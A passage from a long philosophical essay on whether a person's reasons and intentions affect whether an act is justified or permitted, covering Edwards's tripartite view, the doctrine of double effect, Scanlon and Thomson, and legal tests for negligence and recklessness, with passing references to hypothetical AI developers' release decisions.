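One might reply that a consenting patient has no complaint, so the doctor has nothing to justify. Gardner (2010), in *Justification under Authority*, distinguishes two ways consent can work. When someone consents to sex, there is no rape to justify. Consent to an assault often leaves the wrong in place but permits the other person to act for reasons that were previously excluded. Edwards puts surgery in the second category, because any operation is a harmful invasion of someone's body. Anyone who thinks consent removes the wrong entirely will not be persuaded by Operation 2.

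Edwards has another example that does not depend on consent. A person acts for a reason of his own with a weight of 11. He believes, on good evidence, that two reasons count against the act, with weights of 100 and 10, but the weightier one turns out not to exist. We might imagine a man who cuts a neighbour's old raft adrift in a storm because it is scraping against his boat. The damage to his boat would cost slightly more than the raft is worth. He believes, on good evidence, that a child is asleep on the raft, but the child has gone home. His reason outweighs the only real reason against the act, so he passes Simester's test, even though he was willing to send a child out to sea to protect his boat.

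Edwards proposes the *tripartite view*. On this view, a person is justified if and only if he acts for a reason, that reason is undefeated, and he regards it as undefeated on reasonable grounds. The man with the raft is not justified because, on the evidence he had, his boat was nowhere near a good enough reason. The woman in Defender 2 is not justified because she could think her reason good enough only by treating a shove as no less serious than a death. Edwards thinks Gardner ended up with much the same view. By 2010, Gardner held that an act is justified only if the person would still have had an excuse if his reason had turned out to be defeated.

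Edwards has two more cases about killing. In Defender 1, a woman kills someone who is competing with her for a lucrative promotion and, without knowing it, saves many innocent people. Defender 3 is the same as Defender 2 except that the woman knows about the danger to the bystander and does not care. The table shows whether each person is justified on each view, assuming that the balance view is judged by the facts and that operating without the patient's consent is wrong even to prolong his life.

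| Case | Balance view | Gardner's early test | Simester | Edwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defender 1: kills for a promotion | Yes | No, if ambition is an excluded reason | No | No |
| Defender 2: kills to avoid a push, unaware of the bystander | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Defender 3: the same, but aware and indifferent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operation 1: careful, but no consent | No | No | No | No |
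| Operation 2: careless about consent, but lucky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operation 3: careful, with consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Edwards's verdict on Defender 3 is open to doubt. He argues that because the woman is indifferent to the bystander, she must think that avoiding a push is reason enough to kill. But she might think that killing the attacker is permissible only because he is about to murder someone, and use that permission to avoid the push. If she would have put up with the push had nobody been behind her, her grounds for thinking that she may kill are reasonable, even though she isn't killing to save the bystander. Edwards's test would then seem to justify her, while Simester's would not. Edwards's verdict fits a woman who would have killed the attacker even if there had been no bystander, much as developer B would have released its model whatever its check had shown.

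### Mixed motives, instinct and hunches

Gardner's rule that one undefeated reason is enough also covers people with several motives. If Jill shoots Earl both because she dislikes his nose and to save the rival, she has acted for a permitted reason, and her dislike does not change that. She also passes Simester's test, because a "sufficient" reason is one that weighs enough, however strongly it motivated her. She could pass even if she would not have saved the rival without the dislike.

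Someone who finds that too generous might require the good motive to have been strong enough to move her without help. To apply this stricter rule, we would have to know what she would have done in a situation that never arose, which she might not know herself. The rule would also count against people who need some encouragement to do the right thing, such as a rescuer who would have stayed at home without the promise of a fee.

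Simester's test has more trouble with several good motives that are each too weak alone. Suppose a passer-by breaks a shop window worth £1,000 to save two paintings from a fire. The paintings belong to different people and are worth £600 each. Saving both is clearly worth the window, and that is why the passer-by breaks it, but saving either one alone would not be a sufficient reason. Simester could treat saving the pair as a single reason, though he would then need a rule for when reasons may be combined. Gardner and Edwards avoid the problem because they require only that the reasons for the act are weighty enough together.

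Gardner's account easily accommodates acting on instinct. He thinks people in an emergency can be justified, not merely excused, even if they have no time to think. Someone who drags a stranger out of the path of a bus has acted for an excellent reason, whether or not she considered the alternatives.

This rescuer is harder to fit into Edwards's test. Edwards holds that regarding a reason as undefeated means judging that the fact is true, that it counts in favour of the act, and that nothing excludes or outweighs it. The rescuer does not consciously make any of these judgements. Edwards could borrow Gardner's broad notion of belief, which covers everything from firm conviction to the merest inkling, but he would still have to say what makes an inkling reasonable. Training might make a lifeguard's inkling reasonable, but most people who act on instinct have had no training.

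Gardner's early test and Edwards's give different results for hunches. Suppose a constable arrests a man on a hunch that he is guilty, and the man is guilty. Gardner says the constable's reason for acting is what he suspects, the man's guilt, not his hunch. If the guilt is an undefeated reason for the arrest, the constable is justified in taking the chance. On Edwards's test, he is justified only if he had reasonable grounds for the hunch, and otherwise he was just lucky.

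### Neither a failure nor a fluke

Edwards explains his three conditions by comparing justified action with a good shot in basketball. A shot succeeds if the ball goes through the hoop, but the player deserves credit only if it goes in because of her skill, not because a freak gust of wind blew a bad shot in. Edwards calls a performance *apt* if it succeeds because of the person's ability.

He thinks that people have a general ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and that a justified act is an apt use of it. Operation 1 is a failure because the doctor used the ability well but did what she had decisive reason not to do. Operation 2 is a fluke. Operation 3 is the only case in which the doctor did the right thing because she used the ability well.

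On this account, an act can be permissible and blameless but still unjustified, a surprising result that Edwards accepts. Suppose that a police officer shoots a man who is pointing a toy gun at a crowd. Any careful observer would think the gun was real. The man is also about to set off a real bomb, which nobody could have known about. The shot was permissible whether we judge it by the facts, the evidence or the officer's beliefs, and the officer is not to blame. But on Edwards's view it was not justified, because the officer relied, reasonably, on a threat from a gun that was not real, and the bomb, which did give a reason to shoot, played no part in the decision.

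Edwards thinks aptness explains why it is better to be justified than merely excused, and suggests that this is because it is better to succeed through ability than to fail or to succeed by chance. Blame cannot explain the difference, because an excuse also removes blame. Permission does not fully explain it either, because someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella has done nothing impermissible, whether or not they have a justification.

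People do value success that comes from ability, but a shot that goes in with the help of the wind still counts. A supporter of the balance view can agree that the officer's success was a fluke and still say that the shot was justified. Edwards's view also makes credit part of justification again, after Gardner had carefully separated them. The two do not mean quite the same thing by "credit", since Edwards credits the person only for getting it right through ability and can still accept a banal reason. Even so, he requires more than permission and freedom from blame, and it is not obvious that everyone who calls an act justified means to claim that much.

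### If a justified person can still be to blame

In arguing against Gardner and Simester, Edwards assumes that a person who was justified in doing something is not *culpable*, or at fault, for doing it. He says Gardner and Simester accept this too. The woman in Defender 1 is clearly at fault, so on this assumption she was not justified and the balance view is wrong.

Supporters of the balance view need not accept the assumption. They can say that the killing was justified, because it saved many people, but that the woman is to blame for being willing to kill for a promotion. Edwards argues that people who reject the balance view because they think justified people cannot be at fault should, for the same reason, adopt stricter conditions than Gardner's or Simester's. He does not claim to have refuted those who accept the balance view.

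In criminal law, the question becomes why courts acquit people who were justified. If it is because they were not at fault, they go free for the same reason as people with an excuse. Edwards then argues that a justification must be an "excuse plus". There must be an undefeated reason for the act, and the person would have had an excuse without that reason. He leaves open whether the person must also act for that reason. If this isn't required, the officer in the bomb case could be justified after all.

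On this view, the facts that justify an act make no difference to the verdict. A court would acquit people who meet the conditions for an excuse and convict those who do not, whether or not their acts did more good than harm. Edwards accepts this for criminal liability, though he thinks justification still matters to people who want to act well.

Simester (2025), in *On Criminal Law's Fundamentals*, finds it plausible that the question of fault comes first, but he denies that justifications are just a subset of excuses. He cites *Re A (Children)*, in which the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, Mary and Jodie. Mary would die within minutes of the operation, but without it both twins would have died. Simester says that the surgeons would have been without fault only because the operation was justified. Edwards imagines that Jodie had an undetectable allergy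 to an antibiotic, so that the operation killed both twins. The surgeons would then have had no justification, but they would surely have had an excuse. Edwards seems right about this case. He does agree with Simester that the surgeons would have had no excuse for killing Mary for any purpose other than saving Jodie.

A court might instead acquit excused defendants because they were not at fault, and justified defendants because they did nothing wrongful. A supporter of the balance view could then acquit the woman in Defender 1 of murder while still blaming her, and perhaps convict her of an attempt.

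Edwards considers one argument for treating the two groups differently. The law lets people use reasonable force to prevent crimes, so if what Jill does to Earl is murder, a bystander could apparently stop her by force and let the rival die. Edwards replies that force is reasonable only if the reasons for using it are undefeated. Saving the rival's life gives a bystander who knows all the facts a reason not to interfere, so the law would not allow him to stop Jill. This weakens one of the arguments for Robinson's theory, but it means Jill would be guilty of murder for a shot that no fully informed person could lawfully prevent.

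Edwards also objects that if people were at fault only when their acts turned out to be wrongful, fault would depend on luck, which it cannot. The man who cut the raft adrift was just as much at fault even though the child happened to have gone home. But a supporter of the balance view can agree that he was at fault and deny only that this makes the act unjustified. Edwards himself accepts that justification can depend on luck, since a person with excellent evidence may still turn out to be wrong.

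Supporters of the reasons view can still appeal to Gardner's instrumental argument and Edwards's idea of aptness without assuming that justified people are never at fault. But neither shows that the woman in Defender 1 was forbidden to do what she did. Edwards calls an act like hers "justifiable" but not "justified", and someone who uses the balance view to decide what people may do could accept that description. To show that such a person is wrong about permission, a supporter of the reasons view would have to show that people's reasons can change what they are allowed to do.

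## Do a person's intentions affect whether an act is permitted?

The *doctrine of double effect* is the best-known attempt to show that people's intentions can change what they may do. Thomas Aquinas used the idea in the thirteenth century to explain why people may kill in self-defence. He observed that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Someone who hits an attacker hard enough to kill him may intend only to stay alive, in which case the attacker's death is a side effect.

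### The doctrine and the two bombers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. On this version, a person may do something that he expects to have both a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
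3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require the person to keep the harm as small as he can.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bombers. A *tactical bomber* destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. A *terror bomber* kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Supporters of the doctrine say that the tactical bomber may go ahead but the terror bomber may not, because only the terror bomber intends the deaths. In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on intending an innocent person's death is absolute. More flexible versions of the doctrine allow some intended harms, but require a stronger justification for them than for side effects.

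The doctrine forbids some harms that nobody intends. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he wants only to relieve the pain, because the relief isn't worth a death. The doctrine also permits some intended harms, such as amputating a leg to save a patient's life.

Intention in this sense is narrower than motive. The terror bomber may have an excellent motive, ending the war, but he intends the deaths as a means to it. Developer B's motive, revenue, is less admirable, but B does not intend anyone's death. The doctrine could still forbid B's release if the proportionately serious reason had to be B's own, because revenue is not a serious enough reason to accept 500 deaths, though saving 5,000 lives may be.

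### The pilot who asks for advice

Thomson thinks the doctrine is mistaken because intentions have no bearing on what people may do. *Intention and permissibility* (Saemi 2009) quotes her example of a pilot fighting a villainous country. His superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks us whether he may. If the doctrine were right, we would have to reply that it depends on his aim. He could drop the bombs to destroy the factory, but not to terrorise the population by killing the children. Thomson calls this a "queer performance". The pilot needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he won't learn anything about them by examining his own intentions.

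The philosopher T. M. Scanlon agrees. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a commander describing a similar raid to the prime minister. He thinks it would be strange for the prime minister to reply that the raid's permissibility depends on whether the commander would intend the civilian deaths or only foresee them.

Thomson has another argument, about a dying patient in terrible pain that only a lethal dose of a drug will relieve. In a passage quoted in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé, 2019), the only available doctor would give the drug in order to kill the patient, or cannot tell whether that is her aim. If permissibility depended on intention, she would not be permitted to give the drug, and the patient would have to go on suffering. Thomson thinks that cannot be right. Scanlon adds that the patient should not have to wait for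 a doctor with better intentions to come on duty.

The two arguments can succeed or fail separately, because the pilot's case is about what people should consider when they decide, while the doctor's case is about who suffers if someone with a bad aim has to do nothing. The doctor's case would remain a problem even if it were ordinary for people to examine their own intentions when deciding.

### Why intentions seem to matter

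Anyone who thinks intentions are irrelevant has to explain why the doctrine is so attractive. Scanlon compares two hospital cases. In the first, a hospital has enough of a drug to cure either one man with an advanced disease or five people with milder cases, and everyone agrees that it may give the drug to the five. In the second, the five need organ transplants. The hospital could easily save the man with the drug, but if it lets him die, his organs will save all five. Everyone Scanlon has discussed this case with thinks the hospital may not withhold the drug. Yet in both cases withholding the drug from the man allows five people to live. The obvious difference is that in the transplant case the staff would be aiming at his death.

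Scanlon explains the difference without referring to aims. He thinks moral principles contain exceptions, which we identify by asking which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Hospitals have a duty to treat their patients, with an exception for when others need the same drug, but not for when others could use the patient's organs. An exception for organs would treat people's bodies as resources on which everyone has an equal claim. A doctor who withheld the drug to obtain the organs would have a bad aim, but the act would be wrong because the duty to treat the man still applied.

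He treats the bombers the same way. In war, people may use deadly force only for a military objective, and the expected harm to civilians must be proportionate to it. Destroying the factory is a military objective, but demoralising the public is not. Terror bombing is therefore unjustified, whatever the pilot intends. If a raid would both destroy a factory and demoralise the public, it is permissible only if destroying the factory would be enough to justify it.

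Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, finds this ad hoc. The British leaders who ordered the bombing of German cities in the Second World War thought it would help them win, and armies would hardly need laws against attacking civilians if they never gained anything by it. Pomona College's course notes *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019) raise the same doubt, since getting the enemy to surrender sounds like a military advantage. Scanlon can reply that some advantages do not count as justifications, but he then needs to explain why this one doesn't, and he admits he has no full defence of the similar claim about organs.

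In another of Thomson's cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The side track loops back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Scanlon thinks turning it still seems permissible. That is awkward for the doctrine of double effect, because hitting the one person appears to be the means of saving the five, and for Scanlon, who would like a general rule that the benefits of someone's death cannot justify killing that person. He concedes that the correct rule may have to be weaker and more complicated.

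### Permissibility, meaning and blame

Scanlon thinks people overrate intention because they use moral principles in two ways. They use them *deliberatively* to answer the question "May I do this?" and *critically* to judge whether someone, in deciding what to do, gave the right considerations the right weight.

Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. We can criticise him for treating the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he had to keep the promise, we would have told him that he had made it, not that he would be breaking it for money. According to Scanlon, supporters of double effect mistake a fault in the terror bomber's reasoning for what makes the bombing wrong.

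In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) also distinguishes an act's permissibility from its *meaning*. Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that an act's meaning is the significance, for the person acting and for others, of his willingness to do it for the reason he does. If a gangster pays for his dinner only to show off, he acts permissibly but without respect for the restaurant owner. Similarly, if someone phones his sick grandfather only to stop his mother nagging him, he should have a better attitude, but not phoning would be no improvement.

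On Scanlon's account, blame depends on an act's meaning. To blame people is to conclude that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude towards them as a result. For example, someone might stop treating a disloyal friend as a friend. People can therefore be to blame for a permissible act. The spiteful neighbour was allowed to break into the cabin, but the owner would have good reason not to trust him afterwards.

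### Where Scanlon lets intentions matter

Scanlon accepts that intentions can matter as evidence of what someone will do next. A pilot who wants to kill the children in the hospital may come back if they survive, so a commander who knows this has a good reason to send somebody else. That reason is the extra harm the pilot is likely to do.

Intentions can also matter because other people rely on them. Suppose a woman tells a close friend how she plans to run for office, not knowing that the friend intends to run for the same post. It would be wrong for the friend to let her go on. In another of Scanlon's examples, a man pours out his troubles to someone who seems sympathetic but is planning to turn them into a comic novel. The listener may be wronging the man even if the novel never gets written. It can also be wrong to pretend to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit their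 money.

Scanlon thinks the acts in these cases are wrong because they mislead people or take advantage of their mistakes. The listener's intention matters only because the man would not have confided in the listener had he known about it. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, calls this kind of relevance *derivative*, because something else explains why the intention matters.

Intentions can still matter derivatively in many cases. Patients let surgeons cut them open because they assume the surgeons are trying to help them. A surgeon who recommends an operation only for the fee may be abusing that trust, even if the operation is a reasonable one. However, Scanlon thinks we may be able to describe what patients rely on without mentioning intentions, as an expectation that staff won't knowingly make them worse off for other people's benefit. That covers the transplant case,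 but it doesn't obviously cover the surgeon who wants the fee, since her patient may be no worse off.

### Acts that depend on an intention

Some acts are the kind of act they are only because of the intention behind them. Lillehammer imagines a man who is eliminated in the first round of a talent contest after the judges turn away in disgust. An acquaintance tells the man's friends about it in front of him, purely to humiliate him. Everything the acquaintance says is true and would have come out eventually.

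Scanlon could say that the acquaintance exploited someone's vulnerability or is likely to bully people again. Lillehammer thinks neither explanation is needed, because anyone who understands that this was a deliberate humiliation understands why it was wrong. He also doubts that the victim must be worse off, since someone used to the bully might feel only indifference. The cruel manner of the revelation may explain some of the wrong, and a supporter of Scanlon could rely heavily on that explanation.

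The example also weakens the argument about the pilot. If the acquaintance asked whether he could tell the story, "not if you only want to humiliate him" would be a normal answer. So it can make sense to consider one's aims before acting, at least where the act expresses an attitude to someone.

Lillehammer also complains that Scanlon says little about the difference between harming people as a means and harming them as an end in itself. A terror bomber kills civilians as a means of ending the war, but another bomber might kill them simply because he wants them dead. Even if the difference between means and side effects does not matter, it could still be wrong to harm people as an end in itself. However, if the second bomber's raid were the only way to destroy a vital factory, Thomson could again ask why the country should have to lose the war because of his hatred.

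Scanlon also argues that questions of permissibility apply only to options people can choose between. Suppose a woman saves a man she hates, because his heir is her political rival and would spend the inheritance on campaigning. Although she can choose whether to rescue him, she cannot simply choose to see his life as a reason to do so.

This argument is weaker than the one about the doctor. Lillehammer thinks that when people have two reasons that both seem good enough, they can choose which to act on, and Scanlon seems to accept this. Cavanaugh points out that Scanlon allows people to be blamed for things outside their control, and asks why a lack of control should then matter so much to whether an act is permitted.

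### Do the replies defeat the objection?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges both Scanlon's diagnosis and the argument about the pilot. If supporters of double effect were mistaking bad reasoning for a wrong act, they should object most to the acts that come from the worst reasoning. But someone can reason very badly and cause harm only as a side effect, while someone else reasons less badly and intends harm. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks such comparisons suggest that supporters of the doctrine are not making this mistake. Telling people that permissibility depends on their intentions sounds odd, but he argues that we can explain this without concluding that intentions are irrelevant. This removes a reason to believe Scanlon, but it does not show that intentions matter.

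Cavanaugh concentrates on the woman who saves the man she hates. Scanlon thinks supporters of double effect would have to tell her not to save him, but Cavanaugh disagrees. Supporters normally apply the doctrine to acts that nobody has to do, such as bombing a factory, whereas rescuing the man is a duty. Cavanaugh cites Aquinas's example of a man who has a duty to give to the poor but wants only to be admired for it. The man sins if he gives for that reason, but he would break the law by not giving. Cavanaugh thinks the rescuer should likewise go ahead, and that her act would be permissible but also wrong, because people with defective motives produce defective acts.

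Cavanaugh concedes most of what Thomson wanted by accepting that the rescuer may and should act. They still disagree about whether to call the act defective or only the person. Cavanaugh's reply also depends on the rescue being a duty. If the only doctor near the dying patient were a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the reply would not explain why she may relieve the patient's pain.

He also argues from the case of Robynne Hood, a woman who can act on her wish to help the poor only by stealing. If we should reject double effect because it would stop a badly motivated person from doing a good deed, he says, we should also reject the ban on stealing because it stops Robynne from acting on a good motive. But the ban on stealing protects the people Robynne would rob, while telling the badly motivated rescuer to stay away would protect nobody.

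Saemi replies to the argument about the pilot with Matthew Hanser's distinction between kinds of act and particular acts. Driving to the shop is a permissible kind of act, but someone who drives there in a neighbour's car without asking acts impermissibly. On Saemi's view, people act impermissibly if they intentionally do something of a forbidden kind and are not also intentionally doing something that justifies it.

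This explains why two cases of ignorance seem different. The arsonist who unknowingly saves a town acts impermissibly, because he intentionally burned the cornfield but did not intentionally save the town. In Thomson's example, Alfred gives his sick wife what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may give it to her because she needs it to live. Saemi agrees that he may, because Alfred never poisoned anyone, so there is nothing to justify.

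Saemi thinks the pilot can reasonably ask what he is doing. If he is attacking a munitions factory, that is a fact about the raid, and he can consider whether it justifies the civilian deaths without having to search his feelings. This seems a good answer to the objection that it would be absurd for him to think about his aims, but it leaves open whether his aims matter once he knows all the facts.

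Saemi rejects double effect because he thinks people nearly always do intentionally what they foresee. On this view, a terror bomber who knows that his bombs will destroy a factory destroys it intentionally, which could justify the raid. Saemi avoids this result by assuming that his terror bomber is unaware of the factory's military value. His test requires people to know the facts that justify an act, but not to act because of them. The spiteful neighbour and developer B both know the facts that support what they do, so the test seems to permit both acts.

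*Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect* also argues from the point of view of someone deciding what to do, but against Scanlon. Scanlon bases permissibility partly on what people should have known, while the paper argues that it should depend on what they actually believe. That might change the verdict on developer C, which never looks at the evidence, but it would not by itself change the verdict on B, whose beliefs are correct.

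William FitzPatrick, whose view Frugé examines, tries to defend double effect without relying on people's actual intentions. He thinks an act is permissible if it has a sufficient justification that a good person could act on without intending harm. A good pilot could bomb the factory for its military value, so any pilot may bomb it. Frugé objects that if a possible good intention makes an act permissible, a possible bad one should make it impermissible, and many acts could be done with either. FitzPatrick could answer that one good justification is enough, just as one valid proof establishes a theorem even if other attempted proofs fail. But a supporter of the balance view could accept FitzPatrick's version, because it makes the person's actual reasons irrelevant to whether the act is permissible.

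Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, uses a modern version of Aquinas's natural law theory to explain why a person's actual intentions matter. On this theory, people must never set out to destroy a basic human good such as life. They cannot avoid all unintended damage to such goods, since even spending an evening at work may damage a friendship. But they do control what they choose, and what they choose shapes their characters, so choosing to kill makes a person a killer in a way that accepting a death as a side effect does not.

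This is a real rationale, but it depends on accepting the larger theory. Thomson could also say that a claim about what someone becomes by acting is a judgement of the person rather than of the act. Moschella would reply that her theory does not separate the two so sharply, because what people choose partly determines what they do.

Markoč thinks intentions never matter in themselves to whether an act is permissible, but he rejects the most prominent arguments for this conclusion. These include the claims that supporters of double effect confuse two kinds of judgement, that people cannot choose their intentions, and that it is odd to consider intentions when making decisions. He thinks the strongest evidence for his view is that nobody has shown that intentions do matter.

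The argument about looking inward therefore shows less than Thomson thought, but her argument about the doctor is harder to answer. It seems wrong to leave a patient in agony because the only person who can help has a bad intention. A supporter of the reasons view can accept this by holding, as Edwards does, that an act can be permissible but unjustified. That position is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that a bad reason makes a needed act forbidden.

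### How people judge such cases

Supporters of double effect often appeal to ordinary judgement, which psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested. In 2003, Joshua Knobe had 78 people in a Manhattan park read one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, an employee tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money, and the programme goes ahead and harms it. The second story is the same but with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read the first story, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally.

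In both versions, the chairman knew about the side effect and did not care about it. Many philosophers conclude that people's moral views influence what they call intentional. This is a problem for double effect, which requires us to identify what someone intended before we judge the act. If people tend to call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it, a link between calling it intentional and calling it wrong is not evidence for the doctrine.

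The study does not show that people thought the chairman was *trying* to harm the environment. As Scanlon points out, "intentionally" can mean simply that someone knew what he was doing. But that cannot explain the whole result, since the chairman who helped the environment also knew what he was doing.

In 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested several kinds of moral judgement using short stories that varied what someone wanted, what she believed would happen and what did happen. In one, a student is welding metal with a partner, and the versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she expects to, and whether the partner gets burned. Judgements of whether an act was wrong or permissible depended mainly on the person's state of mind, while judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether she had caused harm. Participants put less blame on someone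 who tried and failed to cause harm if the same harm happened anyway from another cause than if it didn't happen at all.

Taken at face value, these results count against Thomson and Scanlon's view as a description of ordinary thought, because on that view a person's state of mind should affect blame much more than permissibility. But a state of mind includes beliefs as well as aims, and someone who expects to burn her partner's hand has a strong reason to stop whether or not she wants to burn it. The word "wrong" is also ambiguous. Someone who calls Jenny's act wrong may mean any of three things that Markoč distinguishes: that she must not do it, that she deserves blame for it, or that it reveals a bad character.

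The choice of examples can also mislead people. Moschella reports Steinhoff's complaint that the two bombers in the usual stories differ in more than their intentions. When Steinhoff keeps everything else the same, he sees no difference in what the bombers are permitted to do.

Better experiments could deal with some of these difficulties, but they would still only measure what people think. Cavanaugh remarks that if double effect is an illusion, it is one that many people share, and Moschella takes its lasting appeal as a reason to reconsider the tradition behind it. That appeal is a fair reason to look for a defence of the doctrine, but it is a weak argument against Scanlon, because he set out to explain why so many people would mistakenly accept it.

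## What changes when the harm is a risk and not a certainty?

The bomber who destroys a munitions factory knows that he will kill people nearby. Most people who endanger others have to decide without knowing whether they will hurt anyone, and even a terrible decision sometimes ends well.

### The doctor who guesses correctly

The standard example comes from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor is treating a patient for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which.

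She should obviously give drug A. Suppose she gives B instead, and it happens to be the cure. Hardly anyone believes she made the best possible choice, because she took an even chance of killing a man to clear up the last of a rash. But if only results mattered, it would have been the best choice, since the patient is better off than he would have been with A.

We can show what was wrong with her choice by assigning invented values of 90 to partial relief, 100 to a complete cure and −10,000 to death. Drug A then has an expected value of 90. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of −4,950, which is half of 100 plus half of −10,000.

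The doctor also knows that A is not the best of the three drugs. A rule to do whatever would in fact turn out best would therefore forbid the only drug she can decently give. This is why most supporters of the balance view judge risky acts by the evidence and not by the outcome. Jackson himself combines the probabilities the doctor assigns with the values the outcomes really have. A careful doctor's probabilities will match the evidence, but those of developer E, which relies on a flattering estimate, will not.

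Objectivists, who judge acts by the facts, have a reply to this. Their opponents are often called subjectivists, but Graham warns in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* that some philosophers use that word for a different view, that a person's motives help determine whether an act was wrong.

An objectivist can say that if B is the cure, the doctor ought to give B. If a colleague who knew this told her, we would naturally say that the colleague was telling her what she already ought to do, not changing what she ought to do. The objectivist can add that she would still be badly at fault for giving B on a guess. Conscientious people care much more about avoiding killing a patient than about avoiding a slightly worse treatment, so a conscientious doctor would give A even though she knew it was not quite the right drug.

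This reply is consistent, but the doctor then needs a second standard, one that depends on the evidence, to decide what to do. The objectivist can keep the word "wrong" for the first standard, but anyone who has to take a risk or make rules about risks will have to use the evidence-based one.

Expected value can also be hard to use. The philosopher Fred Feldman, who discusses Jackson's case, notes that many utilitarians adopted it because people can't know which act will have the best results. He argues that it doesn't solve this problem, because calculating it properly requires listing every option and every possible outcome, with a probability and a value for each outcome. Jackson's doctor has three drugs and simple odds, but few real decisions are that simple. This is a good objection to expected value as a practical method, but it doesn't justify the lucky guess.

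An average also doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads wins 10 and tails loses 1. In the second, heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but nearly everyone would see them as very different bets. People may take the second with their own money, but a trustee who took it with a child's inheritance could hardly defend the choice by pointing out that the average was the same.

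### Negligence and the Hand formula

American tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, has a nearly arithmetical balance test for risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of that precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. An owner who fails to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

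As the law professor Kenneth Simons explains the test in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, people should take an additional precaution if and only if its burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a watchman costs $30 a day. Without him, the barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose that day and doing $50,000 of damage, an expected loss of $50. With him, the chance falls to 1 in 5,000 and the expected loss to $10. He prevents an expected $40 of damage for $30, so the owner is negligent not to hire him. If the watchman cost $45, the owner could do without him, because he would prevent only $40 of the $50 expected loss.

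The owner's motive is not part of this calculation. One owner might leave the barge unattended to save on wages and another because he hopes it will sink a rival's boat. The formula gives the same result for both, although the second owner may also be guilty of something worse. The result does not depend on luck either. An owner who refuses to pay for the $30 watchman is as careless on a calm day as on the day of the accident, but nobody has a loss to sue for then.

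The formula also leaves open who should pay when the owner has taken every worthwhile precaution. The crew of the *Reynolds* were not negligent, but the shipowner still had to pay for the damage to the dock.

Some people dislike the formula because they think it reduces safety to a utilitarian sum. Simons replies that people can weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a precaution without trying to maximise welfare. They might, for example, refuse to count the pleasure someone gets from frightening pedestrians. But then they need to decide which benefits count, and they can't do that with a balance test alone.

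### Recklessness and the purpose of an act

A negligent person has usually failed to notice the risk, while a reckless person knows about it and goes ahead. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given "the nature and purpose of the actor's conduct and the circumstances known to him".

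New York has similar definitions. The New York Appellate Digest describes a case with evidence that a driver deliberately travelled at 134 miles an hour in an area he knew included a sharp turn. The court explained that recklessness and criminal negligence both require a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a gross departure from reasonable behaviour. They differ only in whether the person was aware of the risk.

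The word "purpose" in the Code could mean what an activity is for or what a particular person wants from it. A paramedic might race to hospital with a dying patient only because he enjoys using the siren. His own purpose would be trivial even though the journey's purpose is excellent. Simons observes that the Code gives little guidance about what makes a risk unjustifiable, so supporters of the balance view and the reasons view can both find some support in the definition. The reference to circumstances "known to him" is clearer. It suggests that people cannot defend a risk by citing benefits they didn't know about.

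Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan want to replace all the law's categories of guilty mind with recklessness. In *The Essence of Culpability*, Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) argue that someone is reckless, and therefore culpable, if he risks harm to others for reasons that are not good enough, given how likely he believes the harm to be. Knowingly killing someone is an extreme case because the killer thinks death is almost certain. Killing on purpose is extreme because wanting someone dead is usually one of the worst reasons for endangering them.

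They also think the risk need not be substantial, since a small risk may be unjustifiable if the reason for taking it is bad enough. Simons supports them here, but doubts we can measure culpability simply by comparing risks with reasons. He imagines two people who each want to kill him. Larry fires at point-blank range, with a 99 per cent chance of success. Kim fires from across the room because she wants more of a challenge, and has only a 30 per cent chance. Simons does not think Kim is significantly less culpable than Larry.

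*Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* raises a doubt about ranking crimes by purpose, because someone who kills deliberately but with great reluctance may care more about the victim than a callous person who only takes a risk. This is compatible with Kim's case, since Kim is not at all reluctant. But the two cases together suggest that a person's purpose is only a rough guide to how much he cared about other people.

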